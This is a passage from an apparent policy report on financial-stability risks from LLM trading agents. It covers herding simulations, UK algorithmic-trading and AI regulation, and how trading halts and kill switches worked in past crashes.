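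Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, found that some LLMs, like many people, were more willing to sell shares that had risen in price than shares that had fallen. Such agents would be slower to sell when prices fall.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the same probabilities of buying and selling as the LLM it represented. Value traders on the other side bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the share was underpriced. When prices became volatile, each order moved the price up to five times as far as usual.

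How much selling the market can absorb depends on how fast the value traders trade. In one test, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders buy at that rate only when the price is about $2.50 too low, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. Another seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. By the same arithmetic, the price should fall by about 9.2%, and in the simulation it did, which is roughly the size of the 2010 flash crash.

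The false report barely moved the price when there were no agents. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, rising to 30% of runs with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with all three models. In a market of this size, it therefore takes somewhere between 100 and 300 agents making similar decisions to cause a crash.

| Number of DeepSeek agents | Runs with a fall of 5% or more after the false report | Average fall when an outside seller started a crash |
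|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

The 300 agents held a total of 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 whose sale had lowered the price by 2.6%. Their sales lowered the price further because almost all of them sold within four minutes. Had they sold at an even pace, the price would have fallen by about 4.4%. The actual fall was larger because their sales came in blocks of 300 shares, sometimes bunched together, and liquidity fell as the price moved.

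The last column of the table shows amplification. The 17.3% fall with 400 agents matches the earlier formula with k at about 0.47, close to the rough figure of 0.5 for the gilt crisis. Amplification depended heavily on the model. Luna agents added nothing to the fall because they ignored price changes, and 800 Gemini agents increased it only to 11.6%.

Wang and Saxena also varied the agents and the market to test how much the crashes depended on their assumptions. All but one of these tests used DeepSeek agents. The table shows the share of runs in which the false report caused a crash.

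| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| The report reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents have five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Agents run on three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models limited a crash only when they reacted differently to its cause. It made almost no difference after the report, because all three models sold in response. When an outside seller started the crash, the price fell by 12.8% with 400 mixed agents instead of 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, because the Luna agents didn't join the selling.

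Giving agents different timing helped most, though with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%. This supports the earlier point that the speed of selling matters because buyers need time to arrive.

When the researchers made the market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents for every run to crash, so the threshold of 100 to 300 agents isn't a forecast for a real share. They pointed out that 1,500 was about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 agents would have to own the same share, read the same report within minutes and sell everything at once, and real accounts hold many different shares.

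The agents' behaviour is also based on few observations. Wang and Saxena put each of the 108 situations to each model only three times. The situations covered three different shares, so the simulation had nine answers for each combination of price change, report and past loss. When the researchers resampled these answers, some results changed a great deal. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller outside sale led to a crash in 40% to 100% of runs. The result for the false report is better supported. The researchers repeated that test with Luna making each decision live, using prices that its own sales had already moved, and 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs.

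### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most sharply in whether LLM traders reduced pricing errors or crashed the market. Much of this difference comes from how the simulated prices respond to orders. In the market Ross and colleagues built, the price depends on the average order per trader. A hundred agents that each sell ten shares move it no further than ten such agents would, as if every new trader brought extra liquidity. In the market Wang and Saxena built, the price depends on the total number of shares sold and new agents bring no extra liquidity, so adding similar agents can overwhelm that market but not the first.

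Real markets are probably somewhere in between. New traders add liquidity when they disagree with one another or offer to buy at lower prices. If agents all sell in response to the same report, they add none, and the existing buyers have to absorb the whole sale.

The traders also had different information. The LLM traders that corrected prices had a fairly accurate estimate of the share's value and adjusted their orders to the gap between that estimate and the price. The agents in the crash simulation had no such estimate, saw a false report and sold everything. Accurate news might not prevent this. When Wang and Saxena made the news true, so that the share lost 8% of its value, 400 agents still pushed the price about 10% below the share's new value. The agents were right that the share was worth less, but their instructions gave them no way to tell when it had become cheap.

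Copies of DeepSeek's models sold together in one study and split in another because the studies posed different kinds of decision. A report of an investigation has an obvious interpretation, and nearly every copy reached it. The middle range of the fund game has no single right answer, so small differences in reasoning led to different choices. Agents in a real crisis would face both kinds of decision. They might all agree that a bank's losses were bad news but disagree about whether its other depositors would leave.

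None of these studies put human traders in the same market. The simulations can therefore show that similar AI traders are able to cause a crash, but not that human traders would have done less damage. People also sell on bad news, and a false report can mislead them too.

Most of the models are also older than those now in use. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 date from 2024 and 2025, and even the newer models in the crash simulation were fast, cheap versions. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. If similarity increases with capability, current models would act more alike than the ones in these studies. But they may be harder to mislead. When Wang and Saxena showed the models two other false reports that had moved real markets, Luna kept its shares in 98% of cases and usually replied that the report needed confirmation, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time.

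### Project Logos

Central banks have begun their own experiment, Project Logos, which Breeden mentioned at Sintra. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub and its partners launched it on 4 June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers, so that central banks can observe how the agents behave.

The project also has a comparison group of agents that follow simple fixed rules. Conventional programs can herd too, so the central banks could compare the two groups to find out whether LLM agents add to the existing danger.

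The BIS poster *Project Logos* lists two aims that bear directly on Breeden's warning, which are to identify what makes LLM agents' behaviour correlated and to examine whether the agents amplify price moves under stress. The researchers also plan to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The BIS said at the project's launch that a proof of concept and a report would follow, and Breeden still described it as work in progress at the end of June. The listed aims don't include a comparison with human traders, so the project may show whether LLM agents herd more than older programs but not whether they herd more than people.

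## Whether existing financial rules can govern AI agents

In the simulations, agents did the most damage when they sold together, but most UK financial rules govern one firm at a time. The Bank of England and the FCA have long held that these rules can cover AI because they apply whatever technology a firm uses. At Sintra, Breeden questioned whether this approach was still enough.

### The case for technology-agnostic rules

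A rule about one technology soon goes out of date. If regulators had written one in 2020 for "models that forecast share prices", it would not have covered an LLM agent that reads the news and places orders. A duty to stop trading systems from sending mistaken orders covers both kinds of software, and would cover whatever replaces them. Firms can't escape such a duty by relabelling a product. It also treats equal harms equally, since a sudden sale by a badly written 1990s program hurts other investors just as much as the same sale by an AI agent.

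In early 2026 the FCA told firms that it did "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI". The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that agents' speed and autonomy magnified risks to financial stability. But the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would deal with agents through existing rules, such as those that make senior managers responsible for wrongdoing.

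Trade bodies take the same side. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, argued that regulators should not add rules or guidance prematurely, and should limit any they did add to specific points of uncertainty. According to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, retail finance firms wanted regulators to clarify specific points about how existing frameworks apply. These firms know the technology well, but they would have to pay to comply with new rules, while other investors would bear much of the loss if markets fell.

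Breeden also cited support from firms in her letter of 1 April 2026. She wrote that when the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 how their rules should apply to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting it safely. This is limited evidence that the existing rules are sufficient, because rules that leave firms free to adopt AI can still fail to protect the market from it.

### What UK law already requires

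UK law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. An AI trading agent fits this definition, although legislators wrote it years before anyone traded with LLMs. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the main requirements are in RTS 6, an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, and in MAR 7A, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook.

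When the FCA published a review of firms' compliance in August 2025, these rules required a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market. Someone chosen by senior management had to approve it before use and again after any substantial update. The firm had to repeat its checks every year, including a test with twice the largest trading volume of the previous six months. Automatic controls had to block orders that were too large or too far from the market price, and staff had to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also had to prevent its systems from working in a way that might contribute to a disorderly market.

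CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms reviewed, which trade with their own money, understood their obligations, but compliance varied significantly. Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation* reports that the FCA has since found weaknesses in how individual wholesale banks test their trading algorithms. These firms had trouble controlling software that is mostly easier to predict than an LLM agent.

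Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager answers for a defined part of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA lists this regime among the existing rules that matter for using AI safely. It is harder to judge which steps are reasonable when nobody can predict an agent's responses from its code.

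Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued principles for managing it in 2023. Under these principles, a bank should list its models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and keep checking their results. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that the PRA had written the principles for any technology but deliberately included points relevant to AI. The principles are supervisory expectations for banks, so they don't cover hedge funds.

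Market abuse law prohibits insider dealing and market manipulation, such as placing orders that give a false impression of demand. To impose civil penalties, the FCA doesn't have to prove that a manipulator intended to mislead anyone, which makes the law easier to apply when the trader is software. The law would probably cover an agent like Hall's imaginary Flo if its sales pushed a price to an artificial level without a legitimate reason. But the law allows anyone to sell a share that looks overpriced, even when the market is falling and many others are selling.

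Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a technology supplier whose failure could threaten the UK financial system, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. An AI supplier could qualify. But the regime aims to prevent harm from failed or disrupted services. If an LLM leads fifty banks to sell the same share without malfunctioning, its supplier has no disruption to fix. According to the Bank of England, the FPC concluded in November that the regime would only partially address some of the risks from the most advanced AI. From March 2027 firms will also have to report their important suppliers in a common format. This could show regulators how many firms depend on the same AI company, but not how similarly their agents trade.

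### One sale among fifty-one

Suppose a well-run London bank gives an AI agent £40 million of shares in one company and lets it sell up to £15 million worth an hour. The share price falls 4% on bad news, and the agent sells £10 million worth in half an hour.

| UK requirement | How the bank complies |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading rules | It tested and approved the agent, monitored its orders and kept them within the limits |
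| Senior managers regime | A named manager set the limits and reviewed the tests, and the bank broke no rule |
| Model risk principles | Independent staff validated the agent and keep checking its results |
| Market abuse law | The agent sold because of public news and gave no false signal |
| Critical third parties regime | The LLM's supplier provided its service without interruption |

Now suppose fifty other banks' agents do the same. If every £50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the first bank's sale alone lowers it by 0.2%, but all 51 sales together lower it by about 10%. If that fall causes further selling with a k of 0.5, the total fall is about 20%, even though every bank has complied with every rule in the table.

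The requirement not to contribute to a disorderly market comes closest to covering the banks' combined sales. But each bank made only about 2% of those sales, and none could see what the other agents were about to do. To penalise one bank for the whole fall, the FCA would have to argue that the bank should have predicted how fifty competitors would behave.

The FCA could more reasonably expect each bank to test its agent in a simulated market with fifty copies of itself. The test would reveal the 10% fall, but the bank still wouldn't know whether its competitors' agents behaved like copies, because competitors keep their agents secret. A regulator could find out by giving every bank's agent the same scenarios and comparing the orders they place. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, in which financial firms said how they would respond to a crisis, then responded again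 after learning what the others had done.

A bank that foresaw the problem would have little reason to act alone. If it told its agent to sell half as much, the total price fall would be 10.1% instead of 10.2%, and the bank would lose about £500,000 on the extra £5 million of shares it kept. All 51 banks could be better off if they all sold less, but each does better by selling if the others sell.

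The example doesn't prove that AI needs its own rules, because 51 human traders could legally make the same sales. A rule that applies regardless of technology can also reduce the damage across a whole market. Hedge funds often borrow against gilts in the repo market, where a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later. The haircut is the difference between the bond's value and the smaller amount lent against it. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs £2 of its own money to hold £100 of gilts, so it can hold up to 50 times its own money. With a 5% haircut, it can hold up to 20 times, and with no haircut there is no limit.

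In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), FPC member Stephen Blyth called some minimum haircut on gilt repo "entirely appropriate". The Bank of England says it will publish a plan for reforming that market in the first half of 2027. A minimum haircut would reduce borrowing, so a fall in gilt prices would force fewer sales, whether people or AI agents made the decisions. It wouldn't stop the agents in the example, though, because they had no debts and sold by choice.

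Trading halts also apply to a whole market or share, but they respond only after the price has moved.

### How the dispute developed in 2026

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. According to HFW's *AI in financial services*, the Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" and concluded that they were exposing the public and the financial system to harm. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. HFW points out that the Committee cannot impose legal obligations.

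In her reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the charge of waiting but only partly met the first demand. She said the Bank was developing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests and adding others to its tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and technical failures, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. She defended the existing rules as flexible, though she added that the Bank was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review, including whether "further action or guardrails might be needed".

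The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's response but said she could not understand why the Treasury was taking so long over the suppliers, Insurance Journal reported. By July the first four suppliers were due to enter the regime, and the Treasury designated five more on 17 November, so the regime was in use before the Committee's deadline.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, agreed that technology was moving faster than traditional regulation. In a speech on 24 June, he said the regulator would rely less on detailed rulemaking alone and more on collaboration and oversight of the whole system, according to Charltons Quantum's *United Kingdom FCA Outlines AI First Regulatory Strategy for Financial Services*.

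At Sintra six days later, Breeden said that regulators must "keep asking" whether existing frameworks are sufficient. The April letter had already said the frameworks were under review. Her June speech added a specific reason for doubt, which was that nobody had designed them with autonomous agents in mind. Seers overstated the change in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, reporting for Reuters that the Bank had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation, a "potential shift" after years of insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

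On 14 July, Bobby Dean, an MP on the Committee, asked the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, whether he still thought that existing risk frameworks were fine and that regulators could be technology-agnostic. Bailey did not answer directly. He said that agentic trading systems were still "more talk than actuality", and that the legal liability for an agent's actions had to be clear before such systems became common.

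Bailey explained the problem using the law on people who act for others. A client is liable for shares that someone buys on their behalf, but the buyer can be liable instead if they go beyond the client's instructions. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Bailey thought a bank would therefore be responsible for everything its agent did, but stressed that he was not a lawyer and that this had hardly been tested for AI. John Grady, an MP and former lawyer, asked the Bank for a written answer, according to the Treasury Committee transcript.

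If Bailey is right, banks have a strong reason to restrict their agents. But liability wouldn't have prevented the fall in the 51-bank example, because every agent stayed within its instructions and broke no law.

Also in July, the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform of existing rules, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The review covered consumer services and did not settle what to do about trading between firms.

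By October, Rathi was warning that the pace of AI development had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). In response, the FCA planned to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has and how they would control it in real time and under stress. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company built the AI. This answers part of Bailey's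 question, but it doesn't settle who would compensate a customer or trading partner for losses caused by an agent.

Most of this guidance concerns consumer products, such as agents that move money or arrange loans. The FCA followed it with examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

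The FPC took a position between the two sides at its November meeting. It called existing governance and safeguards "an important foundation" that firms and regulators should build on. It said firms' own controls would have to change as agents became faster and more autonomous, and that the adequacy of safeguards for the whole system would have to be assessed. According to the Bank of England record, the committee didn't set a date for the assessment or name anyone to do it.

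As of early December 2026, no binding UK rule specific to AI trading agents has followed from this. The FPC has two outstanding recommendations, one on pensions regulation and one on mortgages. The FCA's November guidance explains how existing duties apply to agents.

### Why a person can't approve every trade

Suppose a bank's AI agent manages 200 stocks and reviews each one every ten minutes, making 1,200 decisions an hour. If one decision in ten leads to an order, it places 120 orders an hour. A person who took two minutes to check each order could check only 30 an hour, so the bank would need four people to supervise one agent. If bad news caused half of the decisions to lead to orders, the bank would suddenly need twenty people.

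Delay can also make a decision out of date. A sale that made sense at 100 pence may be a mistake at 95, when the agent might choose to buy instead. Human approval wouldn't necessarily prevent herding either. In the example of the 51 banks, 51 supervisors would see the same news and similar explanations from their agents, and most might approve. They might help mainly by taking different lengths of time to respond, since agents in the crash simulation did less harm when they decided at different intervals.

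Under UK rules, someone approves a conventional trading algorithm and the firm then monitors its trading, but a person has never had to approve each order. Breeden's remark that it was unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action is therefore less radical for trading than for payments, where customers are used to confirming each purchase.

Approving a system in advance works less well for an LLM agent because its response to new events is harder to predict. The supplier may also change the LLM after the bank approves the agent. The rules require new approval after a substantial update, so a bank would need to know about the supplier's changes and keep using the old version until it had tested the new one.

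A bank can limit an agent's authority instead of approving each trade. It could let an agent sell up to £2 million of a share in half an hour and require a person's approval for anything larger, so staff would review only unusual sales. If all 51 banks in the example set this limit and nobody approved more, total sales would fall from £510 million to £102 million, and the price would fall by about 2% instead of 10%. But if the limit also applied to purchases, agents would do less to support a falling price. A bank also has little reason to choose a tight limit unless its competitors do too.

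The Mills Review proposed that consumers be able to give agents limited authority, which consumers could withdraw and others could verify. It also discussed giving each agent its own identity, so that firms could tell which agent was acting and for whom. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the UK doesn't yet define an agent's identity, and companies may adopt incompatible standards.

The FPC made a similar point in November, when it described traceability as identifying which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. It warned that weak traceability could make failures harder to find and contain. It was discussing consumer agents, but the point applies to trading too. Since 2018, firms have had to identify the algorithm behind a trade when they report it to the FCA. They use their own codes, which don't show whether the algorithm contains an LLM, or which one. In the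 example, the FCA would see 51 algorithms and could miss that they all ran on the same model. Requiring firms to name the model in each report would help the FCA find the common cause.

Someone also has to be responsible for choosing the limits and responding to alerts. The senior managers regime already provides for this, but it helps only if the manager can stop the agent and understands it well enough to know when to stop it.

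### Why rules in one country may not be enough

Suppose only 20 of the 51 banks have to follow UK rules, and the other 31 trade the same share from abroad. If the UK limits its 20 banks to selling £2 million each, total sales are still £350 million, and the price falls by 7%. The UK banks have sold less, but they still lose money on the shares they kept, so they would have a reason to move their agents to a country without the limit.

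Traders already spread pressure between countries without AI. In its November record, the FPC said hedge funds were using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. Some had to reduce their borrowing, which helped push up interest rates on French government bonds. The effect on gilts was limited, so the episode is better evidence of how a problem could spread than of how severe it would be.

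The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial rules between major economies. Governments created it after the 2008 financial crisis, and Bailey chairs it. On 10 June 2026, the FSB began a consultation on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. Seers reported that the FSB had called for tighter safeguards against the risks of AI agents and considered the agents a distinct challenge for human oversight. The FSB can't make law, so national regulators would have to turn its practices into rules. Even if every country adopted them, practices for individual firms could leave the same gap as UK rules.

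G7 leaders agreed on 17 June that their finance ministers and central bank governors would further discuss AI's risks, including those to the financial system. At Sintra, Breeden argued that countries should build the cooperation they need before a crisis, because AI problems can cross borders through shared technology and global banks. So far, this cooperation has produced consultations and talks.

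If international rules gave every agent the same trigger for selling, they could also make agents more alike, like the five funds that all set their limits at 4%. A shared cap on how much an agent may sell in an hour would be safer, because it would slow selling without making every agent start at the same point.

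## Whether trading halts and kill switches would contain a failure

Rules for individual firms may not stop many agents from selling at once, so the damage also depends on what happens after the selling starts. Breeden raised three safeguards at Sintra: making markets more resilient, building public policy goals into agents' objectives, and using guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches.

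Exchanges have used trading halts since the 1980s, so several real crises are available to test them on.

### Three kinds of halt

A kill switch works inside one firm. It cancels the trading system's open orders, but the firm is left holding what the system has already bought and still has to deal with it. UK firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill switch, but in a survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

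An exchange can also pause trading in one security. In the US, the price of a large company's shares can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators introduced a simpler version in June 2010, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). These pauses are common in turbulent periods. In March 2020 they affected more than 28% of the shares on the two main US exchanges, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

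A market-wide halt stops trading in every share. The US version depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

After a pause, exchanges usually restart trading with an auction at a single price. In this report's first example, three funds sold 3,000 shares when buyers were bidding for only 500 at each penny, and the price fell from 100 pence to 95. Suppose the exchange had paused trading and, within five minutes, new buyers had bid for 2,500 shares at 98 pence. The auction could then have sold all 3,000 shares at 98.

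### What the UK has, and where no one can stop trading

The UK has no automatic market-wide halt like the American one and relies on pauses in trading of individual securities. The London Stock Exchange Group says it sets price thresholds for each security based on its liquidity, size and volatility. When a trade would breach a threshold, the exchange suspends automatic trading and holds an auction. The London Stock Exchange's *LSE ETP Price Monitoring Mechanisms factsheet* (2022) shows that an auction can run longer if the price is still too far from normal, and ends at a random moment within a 30-second period.

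A pause in one share can fail if sellers move to another exchange. But the FCA's *Catching a falling knife* found that when sudden price falls triggered pauses in London, trading on other UK venues largely stopped during the five-minute auction. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that pauses may not improve trading in the paused share but do help stop trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling.

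Trading in bonds and currencies is harder to halt than trading in shares because firms mostly trade them directly with each other. A pension fund that wants to sell gilts asks several dealers for a price and makes a private contract with one. An exchange can halt trading in a share on its own system by no longer matching orders, but to halt gilt trading, an authority would have to make every dealer stop quoting, including those abroad. No single authority has power over all the banks that trade pounds for dollars.

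According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, price-triggered halts are used mostly in share markets, while exchanges for derivatives such as futures often use price limits, which block trades beyond a set price. An exchange could therefore pause gilt futures while dealers kept trading the gilts themselves. In the 2022 gilt crisis, the Bank of England bought gilts instead of trying to stop people selling them. AI agents that trade bonds or currencies would need controls inside each firm, because no exchange could pause them.

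### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies that day's trades in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

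This rule was dangerous because it made the algorithm try to sell more when nervous trading raised the volume. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If 50,000 traded, it would try to sell 4,500. High-speed traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which created a lot of volume but little net buying.

By 2:45 pm, the contract had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

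The five-second pause was too short for a fund manager to check the news, but it probably helped by letting trading programs post new bids without other orders immediately using them up. The fund's algorithm went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began because buyers returned while it was still selling. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single event can't show that prices would have kept falling without it.

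The Dow Jones index fell about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold then in force for a market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that threshold after 2:30 pm.

Other pauses seem to have made the crash worse. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that many market makers' systems stopped trading, as programmed, when prices moved too far. That protected each firm but removed bids for individual shares just as investors were selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and some shares sold for a penny. Many of the sell orders were stop-losses, which automatically sell an investor's shares once the price falls to a set level.

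Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that exchanges should use short pauses followed by auctions more often. A pause stops everyone on the exchange at the same time, whereas the market makers' systems withdrew their bids while others could still sell.

### Knight Capital and the missing kill switch

The case for a kill switch inside a firm is simpler. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital incorrectly installed new code in its order router and set off an old, defective function. The router stopped tracking whether orders had been filled, and in 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013). Knight built up several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

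Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss had built up evenly, a kill switch that worked after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and identifying an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight's overall financial limits weren't connected to the account that received the trades, so nothing stopped the router automatically. Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

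A firm therefore needs to be able to stop a system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. This matters even more for an LLM agent, whose odd trades might be a mistake or a reasonable response to news. An automatic limit on losses or the number of orders can stop the agent without anyone having to decide which.

Knight's failure is the kind Breeden meant by a faulty model. A kill switch would have protected the firm and probably the market. It would have done little in the earlier example of the 51 banks, because no bank had a reason to use it.

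### When switching off agents removes the buyers

A supervisor could instead order every firm to switch off its AI agents. Whether this helped would depend on how much of the selling came from the agents and how much of the buying. Recall that k measures how far each 1% fall in price causes selling that lowers the price again. Switching off the agents reduces the selling, but it also removes their bids, so each remaining sale moves the price further. If price impact rises in proportion to the lost bids:

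New k = k × (1 − agents' share of the selling) ÷ (1 − agents' share of the bids)

Suppose k is 0.5, the price first falls by 2%, and agents place half of all bids.

| Agents' share of the selling | New k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 10% |

If nobody used the kill switch, the total fall would be 4%. Switching off the agents helps when they are mostly sellers but does serious harm when they are mostly buyers. A supervisor would have to find out within minutes which they were, and current trade reports don't show which algorithms contain an LLM. Stopping all trading avoids this problem, because people can't keep selling after the agents stop buying.

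### The American halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker has stopped trading on five days since 1988, four of them in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reviewed those four halts.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
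| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were also less volatile after trading resumed, but they fell further on all four days. There was no reason for the halts to prevent that, since the pandemic had made companies worth less.

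The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in related futures by hand about a minute after each halt began, with people coordinating the process on a conference call. Only about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Fast AI agents could sell far more in a minute, so the two markets would need an automatic link.

The working group consisted of exchanges and other industry bodies that set trading rules, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thought it would probably have been fine without them, MIT Sloan reported. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened if trading had continued.

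### How China's halt made people rush to sell

China introduced its own market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed its loss reached 7%. On 7 January, the index hit both thresholds so quickly that the whole session lasted half an hour, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

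China's exchanges suspended the circuit-breaker rule that day. The regulator denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). A later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts had delayed price adjustment and increased volatility.

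Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell about 4.5%. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the index reached the next threshold, a fall of about 7%, and the market closed for the day. In both countries, a further fall of less than three percentage points after the first halt was enough to prevent anyone from selling until the next day. The first and second US thresholds are now six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

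Chen and colleagues call this rush the "magnet effect", and in their model it can happen without any panic. Suppose optimists value a share at 100 pence and pessimists at 80. In a normal market, the price is an average of the two values, weighted by how much money each group has. Optimists often buy with borrowed money, which is risky if they can't sell when the news gets worse. So they want to sell shares to repay their debts before a halt, but the pessimists will pay only 80 pence.

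If optimists hold 90% of the money, the price drops from 98 to 80 as the halt arrives. If they hold half, it drops from 90 to 80. The drop is larger when pessimists hold less of the money, which may be surprising.

The model is a limited guide to the American system. Once halted, its market stays closed until the end of the period, which is closer to China's 7% closure than to a 15-minute pause. The model also assumes that the market works perfectly to begin with, so there is no panic or faulty software for a halt to fix.

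In a published version of their paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) test the model on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, volatility and trading volume rose when the index got closer to the threshold for a halt. This supports the theory, but prices also tend to become more volatile in a sharp fall without a halt, so the threshold may not be the only cause.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020, for example, the index fell just over 6% and went no further. The group also pointed out that prices had continued to fall after each halt, which suggests that traders weren't selling because a halt was near. That argument is weak, because traders could have rushed to sell before a halt and still found more reasons to sell afterwards. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges,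 an industry body, provide better evidence for the group's view. They found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the 2020 halts.

### Whether agents would learn to anticipate a halt

AI agents could make the rush worse because the thresholds are public and easy to track. An LLM's training text probably describes them, and an agent that learns by trial and error could discover them by losing money in a halt.

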